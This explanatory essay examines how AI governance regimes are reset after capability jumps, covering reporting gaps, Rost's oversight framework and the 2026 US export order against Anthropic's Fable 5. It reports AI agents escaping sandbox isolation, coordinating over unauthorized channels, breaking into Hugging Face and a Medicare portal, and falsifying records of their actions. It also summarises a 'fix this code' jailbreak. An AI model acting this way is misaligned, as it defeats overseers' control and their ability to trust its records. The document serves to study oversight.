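# How governance institutions are reset after sudden changes in AI capability

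## What a capability jump does to existing oversight

AI governance is the collection of laws, agencies, contracts and company policies through which people oversee the development and use of artificial intelligence. People designed most of it for the AI systems they had at the time or expected soon. When systems gain abilities that nobody planned for, existing oversight can stop working long before anyone repeals it, and governments and developers have to improvise.

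A *capability jump* occurs when AI systems' abilities grow faster than the institutions overseeing them can adapt. Whether a rise in ability counts as a jump therefore depends on how quickly institutions adapt as well as how quickly AI improves. A *governance regime* is the set of rules, bodies and habits a society uses to oversee a technology at a given time, and a *reset* is the rapid replacement of one regime by another.

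Resets tend to follow a common order. First, a shock such as an accident or an attack shows people with the power to act that existing oversight is weak. Officials respond with a *stopgap*, a measure under powers they already hold, because no law made for the purpose exists yet. Interim rules follow, often guidance or voluntary agreements, which make the stopgap predictable enough for companies to plan around. The final stage is a *settlement*, a lasting arrangement such as a statute, treaty or charter. Some resets stall at interim rules for years, and a new shock can arrive before the old one is settled.

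*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, traces governance regimes in other fields to shocks. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led to agreement on international nuclear safety norms, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 produced the Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules for banks. These are mostly cases in which a regime did emerge, so they suggest that resets need shocks but are weaker evidence that a shock will produce a reset. The financial crisis is also a weaker example than it appears, because the political economist Eric Helleiner found far more continuity than transformation in the reforms (cited in Rost, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, 2026), and the Board has no enforcement authority.

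Three ideas from political science help to explain the pattern. The first is *punctuated equilibrium*, in which short bursts of change interrupt long periods of stability. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones borrowed the term from evolutionary biology in the 1990s to describe American policymaking. They argued that a legislature can attend to only a few subjects at once, so it leaves most of them to specialist committees and agencies, which make small changes. Pressure builds until some event pushes a subject onto the main agenda, and then policy changes a lot at once.

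A *critical juncture* is a short period in which the usual constraints loosen and people's choices have unusually lasting effects. Offices, staff and precedents build up around whatever officials chose in a hurry, and each makes that choice harder to change later, so a stopgap can matter more than its drafters intend.

The *Collingridge dilemma*, set out by David Collingridge in 1980, is that society can easily change a technology's course early on but does not yet know enough about its effects to say how. By the time the effects are clear, firms and users depend on the technology, and controlling it has become slow and expensive. A capability jump makes both problems worse, because lessons from one generation of systems become less useful when the next arrives, while dependence keeps growing.

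### How oversight fails

Most rules depend on a trigger fixed in advance. The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, sorts applications into risk tiers by use. It also presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold is a proxy for capability, but the level of capability it corresponds to changes over time. Developers can keep improving a model after its main training run, and more efficient training reaches the same ability with less computation, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in a different context in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* A model can therefore stay below the threshold and still have the capabilities that legislators meant it to catch.

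Public release is another common trigger for oversight, and an incident in July 2026 showed its limits. AI agents (programs that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision) belonging to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing the hacking skills of several models, with reduced safeguards, in environments meant to isolate them from the internet. The agents got around the isolation, shared findings through unauthorized channels, and searched other companies' machines for ways to pass the test. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and delayed some of its training runs.

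The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a rule that takes effect at release would never have applied to it. Chan and colleagues find this gap in current mandatory reporting rules, which either cover companies' internal use of AI for research inadequately or do not specify what to report.

Even where a trigger works, the overseer has to understand what it is looking at, and Wilkinson and colleagues note that private companies control most of the relevant data on AI capabilities and failures. The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in illustrates the problem. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that they worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Two of them came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, and one from Redwood Research,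 a safety research group. They established that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and that 700 had joined the attack. But their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the effectiveness of its safeguards, the extent of the compromise or the quality of the company's own inquiry, as Greenblatt (2026) explains in a summary. They took no payment, and OpenAI gave them roughly 1,300 transcripts, which is a lot by past standards, but only on terms the company had agreed to. According to The Decoder, METR has since argued that a thorough inquiry would require running the models to reproduce the behavior, interviewing staff and searching the training data.

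Public bodies are often worse placed. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reviews several of them. Britain's AI Security Institute tests the most capable models but cannot block a release it considers unsafe or compel a developer to disclose anything. By early 2025, only three of the EU's 27 member states had designated both national authorities that the AI Act requires. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices that use AI, has lost about 15% of its workforce while submissions increase.

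There was a knowledge gap within OpenAI as well as between the company and the state. One internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp the significance of either. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion, and OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

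Late reporting did more damage in Australia. On June 19, 2026 an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public as well as public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident by August 12, after a retrospective review of its agents' activity. It emailed the responsible agency on September 10, at an address for tip-offs from the public, and almost 36 hours went by before the agency's staff began to deal with the message. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. (Prime Minister Anthony Albanese initially dated the breach to July 18; the tabled documents and Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, put it in June.)

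Different parts of this delay need different remedies. Of the 92 days between the breach and the prime minister's office hearing of it, up to 54 passed before OpenAI had a record of the event, at least 29 more before it told the agency, and nine inside the government. A legal reporting deadline normally runs from discovery, so it would have shortened only the second stage. Shortening the first stage, which was the longest, would require better monitoring of agents inside companies, which few reporting laws address. Australia also had little fallback, because its own security agencies had not detected the breach. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) quotes the prime minister's complaint that OpenAI took "way too long". The minister responsible said the government had not been confident it knew what the agent had done until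 OpenAI briefed officials, twelve days after the email.

The harm was slight. The government said no personal information was involved, and the deputy prime minister called the data "not particularly sensitive". The incident still led to a taskforce and a rapid review, and it strengthened the government's case for dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027.

Legislation is still slower than model releases. The EU AI Act took more than three years to pass and will be hard to amend, according to *The closing window for AI governance*, an analysis by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The think tank also worries that the Act may have come too early and committed institutions to a course that AI will not follow. Both concerns are reasonable, and together they illustrate Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology is easiest to regulate before its effects are known.

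### Why steady progress can arrive as a shock

None of this requires a sudden leap in the technology. CFG cites estimates that the computing power used in training has grown four- to fivefold a year, while algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. Together these multiply the effective input to a model by 12 to 15 annually. If that rate holds for the three years that a law takes to pass, the newest models at the end will have some 1,700 to 3,400 times the effective input of those the drafters first studied. Ability does not rise in proportion to input, but the newest models will still be very different from the ones the drafters studied.

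Many tasks that worry regulators consist of a chain of steps that must all succeed. If an agent completes each step of a 50-step task with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of finishing is *p*⁵⁰. At *p* = 0.90 that is about half of one percent, at 0.95 it is 8%, and at 0.99 it is roughly 60%. Real agents retry and find ways around obstacles, so these numbers illustrate only the shape of the curve. An agency that hears only of completed break-ins therefore sees almost none for years and then a great many, even though an engineer tracking *p* would have seen it rise gradually.

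On December 5, 2026, the competing AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at each company had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had always existed in the mathematics, but the ability to find them was new. They do not affect the newer US "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Even so, these few findings led both companies to move the switch of their own systems to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027, which removed most of the slack from a plan built for gradual change.

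Reporting seems to have gone much better here than in the Medicare case, at least to the US government. The companies say they told officials promptly and consulted them closely on what to disclose and when. But they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot measure the delay as they can in Australia.

It is not yet clear whether progress is also about to speed up. Chan and colleagues, who include academics and senior figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, describe the last few years as rapid but "largely steady", and they report evidence on both sides. By Anthropic's figures, AI was doing 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only broad human supervision, up from 1% in March. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days, and good benchmark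 scores do not always bring real gains in productivity. A company that automates most of its coding can also still be limited by something else, such as computing power for experiments.

The case for acceleration rests on a feedback loop. Once AI does all AI research, better AI means more research labor, while each further improvement becomes harder to find. The returns to research effort, *r*, measure the balance between these two effects. If *r* is below 1, progress slows; at 1, its pace holds steady; above 1, it accelerates for as long as *r* stays there. Estimates from three subfields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9. At those values, and with no other bottleneck, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, so a year of advances at today's pace would take about five weeks.

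That is a large conclusion to rest on limited historical data, and the same authors call the evidence on computing bottlenecks mixed. They also judge that productivity gains so far are too small to start the process. But a legislature has a problem whatever the value of *r*, since even steady progress outruns a three-year law. If progress accelerates, a settlement could be out of date before it takes effect.

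### Overseers who cannot follow what they oversee

The failures above are failures of speed and information, and more staff, wider reporting duties and quicker procedures would help with all of them. Tony Rost of the Superintelligence Governance Institute asks whether such repairs stop working beyond some point. *Cognitive Comparability* argues that theories of government share an unstated assumption that those who govern and those they govern have roughly equal cognitive abilities. Citizens cannot judge reasons they cannot follow, and a legislature cannot hold an agency to account for work it cannot assess.

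Rost lists six conditions for acceptable authority and treats each as necessary:

- **Legitimacy:** the people whom a decision binds can understand and reasonably accept the reasons for it.
- **Accountability:** someone can see what the authority does, demand a justification and impose consequences.
- **Corrigibility:** people can correct the authority or shut it down.
- **Non-domination:** nobody holds an uncontrolled capacity to interfere arbitrarily in other people's lives, however benevolently they use it. The idea comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit.
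- **Subsidiarity:** power sits at the lowest level that can exercise it effectively.
- **Resilience:** the failure of one part does not bring down the rest.

Rost tests this list against a case in which a superintelligent system governs, rather than being regulated by humans. The system has a limited constitutional mandate that humans can override and must periodically renew, and Rost assumes that it at least tries to do its job. Four conditions still fail for structural reasons. Legitimacy fails because citizens cannot follow the system's reasoning even with full access to it. Non-domination fails because the gap in ability is itself the uncontrolled power, and replacing officials or rewriting mandates does not remove it. Subsidiarity erodes as legislatures hand over one task after another to the body that performs best, especially in a crisis. The fourth fails because a single system at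 the top is a single point of failure.

Rost thinks better design might repair the last two, for instance through enforceable limits on the mandate and several systems that check one another. Legitimacy and non-domination would need new political theory. Accountability and corrigibility depend on technical progress, so Rost counts their failures as contingent. Rost also finds that the checks stop being independent when overseers cannot evaluate the authority at all, so transparency, answerability and sanctions weaken together. An opaque central bank, by contrast, may still have to answer to a committee of legislators, who can rely on their own staff economists.

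One objection is that the argument is circular, because democratic theory requires comprehensible reasons and a system defined as incomprehensible must therefore fail. Rost replies that the framework gives varied results for ordinary institutions. This seems to answer only part of the objection, since it shows that some institutions can pass the test, but the superintelligent system still fails on legitimacy because of how Rost specified it. The result is better read as an account of the assumptions behind existing theories than as a discovery about machines.

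Rost's companion paper considers how much of this applies to present systems, where humans still do the governing, and rates six existing arrangements on the same conditions. It includes the IAEA, the international nuclear inspectorate, as an analogy because many proposals for AI borrow from it.

| Arrangement | Strong | Adequate | Strained | Failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing algorithms (US courts) | – | Corrigibility, subsidiarity, resilience | Legitimacy, accountability, non-domination | – |
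| FDA rules for AI medical devices | Accountability, corrigibility | Legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity | Resilience | – |
| EU AI Act | – | Corrigibility, subsidiarity, resilience | Legitimacy, accountability, non-domination | – |
| IAEA nuclear safeguards | Accountability, subsidiarity | Legitimacy, resilience | Corrigibility, non-domination | – |
| UK AI Security Institute | – | Accountability, subsidiarity | Legitimacy, non-domination, resilience | Corrigibility |
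| Developers' voluntary commitments | – | – | Corrigibility, subsidiarity | Legitimacy, accountability, non-domination, resilience |

The voluntary commitments of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, fail four conditions. The superintelligent case also fails four, but with subsidiarity in place of accountability. The cause here is more ordinary, because the companies wrote the commitments, judged their own compliance and revised the terms when they chose. That arrangement would also rate badly outside AI, for example at a chemical plant. Rost acknowledges that the most capable systems in the sample also have the weakest institutions, so six cases cannot show whether capability or institutional weakness produces the strain. Excluding the IAEA and the voluntary commitments, the number of strained or failing ratings is 3, 1, 3 and 4 in order of rising capability,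 which is a weak trend. One person also devised the framework and assigned every rating.

The companion paper's claim about disclosure looks more useful. Forcing a company to open its files works when outsiders can understand what is in them, as with a secret sentencing formula. It stops working when a system behaves differently during tests, or when the company runs its own oversight.

The Hugging Face incident came close to that boundary. Some agents tried to falsify the records of what they had done, and Greenblatt reports deliberate false entries in more than 7% of the transcripts. The attempts that investigators saw were trials that were easy to notice, and they did not see any agent succeed in altering the underlying record. Once OpenAI gave them access, three people worked out what the agents were doing and why. Cognitive comparability therefore still held for these systems in July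 2026, and oversight was limited more by lack of access than by lack of understanding. This may change, since Chan and colleagues note that recent generations of models have become harder to oversee.

Nothing in the Medicare breach was beyond human understanding either. The cryptographic findings fit Rost's scheme less well, because publishing the methods would let outsiders check the companies' account but would also give attackers the methods.

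The corrigibility rating quickly became outdated. In explaining it, Rost wrote that no institution could compel a frontier developer to modify, delay or withdraw a model, but in June 2026 the US government did so with an export-control order, before Congress had passed any law for the purpose.

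## Emergency powers used before a law exists

That order relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a law about what American companies may send abroad. Officials who wanted an unsafe AI model off the market had to use a power Congress had written for another purpose.

An *emergency power* is legal authority to act faster, or with fewer checks, than ordinary law allows. Governments use the ones they already have mostly for practical reasons. An existing power needs no vote and already has an agency to administer it and penalties to enforce it. Legislators also tend to write national-security laws broadly, because they cannot list future threats, so officials can often apply an old law to a new problem. These laws often let officials skip slow steps as well. For example, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the Commerce Department can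 impose an export license requirement by letter, without first publishing a draft rule and inviting comments.

The Trump administration had also left itself few other options. Its executive order of June 2, 2026, set up voluntary testing of advanced models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that a government unwilling to consider broader safety rules may be left with only one-off private directives.

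### The main American tools

American officials have four main tools of this kind.

| Tool | What triggers it | What it permits | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls (Export Control Reform Act, 2018) | A finding that a technology is emerging and essential to national security, or that an item may reach foreign military intelligence | Commerce can require a license for exports and for releases of technology to foreigners | Does not cover use by Americans at home |
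| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA, 1977) | The president declares an emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad | The president can block or regulate transactions and property in which foreigners have an interest | Exempts "informational materials" |
| Defense Production Act (1950) | The president finds that a measure would promote the national defense; no declared emergency is necessary | The government can put its orders ahead of other customers', allocate materials and services, and survey industry | Congress wrote it mainly to get things produced |
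| Procurement exclusion (Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 2018) | An agency head finds in writing that exclusion is necessary to reduce a supply chain risk and that milder measures are not reasonably available | The agency can bar a supplier from its contracts and subcontracts | Covers only work for the government |

None of these laws contains a test for whether a product is safe enough for the public. In October 2023, President Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act's survey power to make developers report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Act is better suited to finding out what companies are building than to stopping them. Export controls and IEEPA can cut a company off from private customers but, as written, only from foreign ones.

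### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it, "until further notice", to get an individual license before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access to it, anywhere in the world. The requirement also covered people in the United States who were neither citizens nor lawful permanent residents, including some of Anthropic's staff. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties.

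This was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a license for something it could previously do without one. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly, mainly to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, and public restrictions often followed. The letter to Anthropic was far broader because it applied to every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. The law firm Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these legal grounds so broadly in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

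Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the export statute allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows the government to require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick named that risk. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he did not explain which intelligence uses the models made possible. Anthropic also said he gave no details of the concern.

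Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off that night for everyone, including Americans. More time might not have helped much. The R Street Institute, a think tank, notes that people sign up for such services with little more than an email address and can easily disguise their location. A location filter also can't distinguish a foreign engineer from American colleagues in the same San Francisco office.

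The wider effect may have been intentional. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted Fable off the market for everyone, and used export law knowing that Anthropic could comply only by shutting the model down. This motive is inferred, but it fits an administration official's remarks in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, which describe aims that depend little on users' nationality. The official said the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems.

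Commerce lifted the order in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Selected US organizations therefore regained access to Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than Fable, while the public still could not use Fable. On June 30, after 18 days, Lutnick ended the license requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide on July 1.

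### Two accounts of the jailbreak

A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Both sides agree that an outside company found one for Fable 5 and that officials heard about it. Anthropic says the company was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The two sides disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was and what happened next.

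David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the government's side, which Rozenshtein summarizes. Sacks said a "highly credible trusted partner" had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon operable. He said the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and issued the order as a last resort after Anthropic refused. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When members pressed him on whether the bureau had done that analysis itself, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body elsewhere in the department.

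In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5.

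Katie Moussouris, a security expert, reviewed the research paper at Anthropic's request and concluded that the export controls harmed US cybersecurity. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis, the researchers took open-source code with known flaws, added code with deliberately planted flaws, and asked the models to check it for security problems. Fable refused, but the researchers then got around the safeguard by asking the models to "fix this code".

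Anthropic has the better evidence on severity. It named the models that matched Fable's results, so others can repeat the comparison, whereas officials described the danger only in general terms. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But the matching results cover only one technique. An official on June 12 could reasonably have worried that others would follow a bypass found within three days of release, and Anthropic says that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

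It is harder to judge whether Anthropic had a fair chance to act first. Sacks and the official who spoke to Axios say the administration asked it to. Anthropic denies that anyone genuinely sought its cooperation, according to CEPA. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick when the Commerce Department first raised its concern, through what channel, and whether it had requested a voluntary pause (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

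Anthropic fixed the flaw, however severe it was, by training a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. During routine coding, it also blocks harmless requests more often than before, which hinders people who use the model to repair software.

### Whether access counts as an export

An export ordinarily means sending or taking a controlled item out of the United States. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as exporting it to that person's home country, which is called a *deemed export*. The order's legality depends largely on whether Anthropic "releases" a model when it lets somebody use it.

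The order would have been easiest to defend if it had covered only the *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with enough computing power run it. But customers never receive the weights, since they only send prompts over the internet and get answers back. A control on weights alone would therefore have affected mainly Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein notes that these might include the researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

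Commerce could instead have tried to control dangerous outputs. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, so instructions for a cyberattack might qualify if the attack software is itself subject to export controls. An advantage of this theory, which Rozenshtein also raised, is that a user plainly does receive each output. However, Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and did not identify any outputs, or any controlled items that the models would help someone make.

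Lutnick restricted access to the running model, which existing export control law does not clearly cover. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which Commerce explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Cloud computing is a closer comparison. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that companies rely widely on these opinions and that they are still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

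The government's best reply is probably to point to *distillation*, which means training one model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. If enough access lets a foreign laboratory copy much of a model's ability, then access starts to look like a slow transfer of the model. Anthropic has itself warned that laboratories such as DeepSeek use distillation in this way.

Harvard Law Review argues that the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a release, by analogy with object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. A skilled person can laboriously work backward from object code to the source code that programmers write, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. The analogy is good but not decisive, because the regulations explicitly exclude object code but have no comparable exclusion for AI models, and distillation may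 be more practical than reverse engineering a large program. The advisory opinions seem the stronger objection because they deal with remote access directly.

The House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 requires before officials identify an emerging technology. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said "is informed" letters do not need one. That may be a sufficient answer for the regulation on military intelligence, but it does not obviously cover the interim control, for which Congress wrote a separate procedure.

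Other legal bases had weaknesses of their own:

- **A listing.** Commerce could have put the models on its public control list. A Biden-era rule would have created an entry for model weights, but the Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025. Mayer Brown suggests a holding category for items not yet on the list, which would at least have shown every developer where the threshold was.
- **Sanctions under IEEPA.** The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services. But a model and its answers arguably count as informational materials, which IEEPA exempts.
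- **The emergency over communications technology.** Executive Order 13873 declared an emergency about foreign adversaries exploiting weaknesses in American information systems. It was aimed at imports, so it fits a ban on exports poorly.

Rozenshtein called the legal framework "at least facially plausible", but wrote before Lutnick's letter became public and had to guess at its contents. Harvard Law Review, which had the letter's text, found its legal backing "novel and uncertain". Harvard Law Review's more skeptical view looks right for ordinary customers, but the government's case is much stronger for employees who can handle the model weights.

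Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on June 23. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company had built its platform around Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded the export statute. Legion also argued that the models are informational materials. It asked the court to vacate the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026).

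Commerce withdrew the order a week later, and the suit's current status is unclear. The withdrawal may have left the court with no live dispute to decide, although American courts sometimes still hear such a challenge if the government could repeat the action. Commerce can use the same legal theory again unless a court rejects it.

### The Pentagon's supply chain designation

Anthropic was already in court with another part of the government. Its contracts with the Pentagon, now officially the Department of War, barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept, and the company refused on February 26.

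On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk, and on March 6 the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws this sequence from the court's opinion. CEPA and the R Street Institute say the government had never applied the label to an American company.

The Pentagon used two procurement laws against Anthropic, which has won on one and lost on the other. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation under the narrower law. Lin found that officials wanted to make a public example of the company for criticizing the government, as Huamani reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). She wrote that they had no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model.

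A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the broader 2018 law by two votes to one. That law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The majority held that the law does not require a bad motive, so Anthropic's good intentions made no difference. Anthropic also said it had no remote kill switch, but the majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training and that the department cannot stay on old versions forever.

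The two rulings are legally compatible, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. Their factual findings are harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism, while the appeals court found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson, in dissent, read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and would have limited it to deceptive and subversive acts, which would not include openly enforcing a contract. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The majority's reading does seem to lead there, since every developer decides during training what its models will refuse. The department must still show that exclusion is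 necessary and that milder measures are not reasonably available, but the majority accepted a "clean break" without an inquiry into each use of Claude.

Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. The full court has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

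The two orders reflect opposite but compatible concerns about Anthropic's restrictions. The Pentagon excluded Claude because the restrictions might block uses the military wanted, while Commerce restricted Fable because they might fail.

The procurement law also gives a company considerably more procedural protection. An agency head must make written findings and must normally give the supplier notice and a chance to respond before acting. The supplier then has 60 days to petition the appeals court. Hegseth used an exception for urgent cases, so Anthropic received the supporting material only on March 19, after the exclusion. The court held that any error was harmless because Anthropic had since made its case to the department and lost. The process gave Anthropic little protection, but it did produce a reasoned judgment within seven months.

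### What the export order gained and lacked

The export letter's main advantage was speed. Officials acted three days after Anthropic released the models, and Anthropic took them offline within hours. The letter also gave the government a lot of bargaining power. By the end of June, Anthropic had trained the new classifier, offered officials expanded early access to future models and their safeguards, and promised to tell the government about malicious activity.

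Some of the order's critics accept that a government needs such a power. Transformer argues that private companies should not decide what risks society bears, and Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair statutory process. If a public model really were giving strangers working cyberweapons, waiting years for a statute would be hard to defend.

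The order had few other merits as regulation. Anthropic and its competitors had no published standard for how much danger would lead to a ban. Anthropic got no formal notice or hearing beforehand, and the letter set no end date. The missing end date is especially hard to justify because the official who spoke to Axios thought the government could harden its systems within a few weeks. An automatic expiry after 30 days, with an option to renew, would have had almost no downside for the government.

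Lutnick's June 30 letter left these gaps open. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the specific terms of those commitments are secret, and that the letter sets no criteria for a new ban and grants no right to a hearing or appeal.

Without a standard, outsiders also cannot tell how much safety or politics influenced the decision. The R Street Institute points out that Commerce took no similar action over GPT-5.5, although the same technique worked on it, and sees selective enforcement against a company the administration dislikes. Hegseth's public celebration of the order added to that suspicion. None of this proves that hostility was the motive, but Commerce could have used a published threshold to rebut the charge.

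The ban also harmed security and trade. Companies lost a tool for finding and fixing flaws in their own software, while foreign attackers could still use Chinese models outside American control. The administration was also running a program to promote American AI exports. In the Axios article *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, said the order showed that the program's strategy no longer mattered to decision makers. A White House spokesperson defended the order as an effort to balance innovation and national security.

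The case for giving governments some power to act quickly seems much stronger than the case for how it was used here. The government could show only a modest danger, and it gave up protections that would hardly have delayed it.

Other developers have had to consider the precedent. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to approved customers. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward under a voluntary system. Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools" at its disposal to limit the spread of their models.

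## How stopgaps turn into standing rules

OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 in response to a request. A second export-control order wasn't needed because the Commerce Department had already shown every developer what could happen to those that refused.

Improvised measures often become routine in stages. An official uses an old power once, which sets a precedent. Companies then cooperate when officials ask, because they know officials could use the power again. The government creates an office with staff and procedures to manage that cooperation, and legislators eventually write a statute around what the office already does. Each step makes the next one easier. For example, a company that has built a process for government testing loses little if testing becomes compulsory, and may prefer that its competitors bear the same cost.

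The United States went through most of these steps in 2026, though in a different order. On June 2, the president ordered the machinery built, ten days before the precedent that made it important.

### Executive Order 14409

The order President Trump signed that day was a reduced version of an earlier plan. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes weeks of conflict inside the White House and a draft, abandoned in May, that proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. The final text gave federal agencies 60 days, until August 1, to produce a set of tests and a voluntary framework.

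The classified tests measure how good a model is at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that standard. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days.

The official text of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), places the 30 days before the developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. Public release comes later, so the whole wait could exceed the month that press accounts usually describe. The order also created a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. Early access is sensible enough, because it gives the clearinghouse's members time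 to patch systems before attackers can use the same model.

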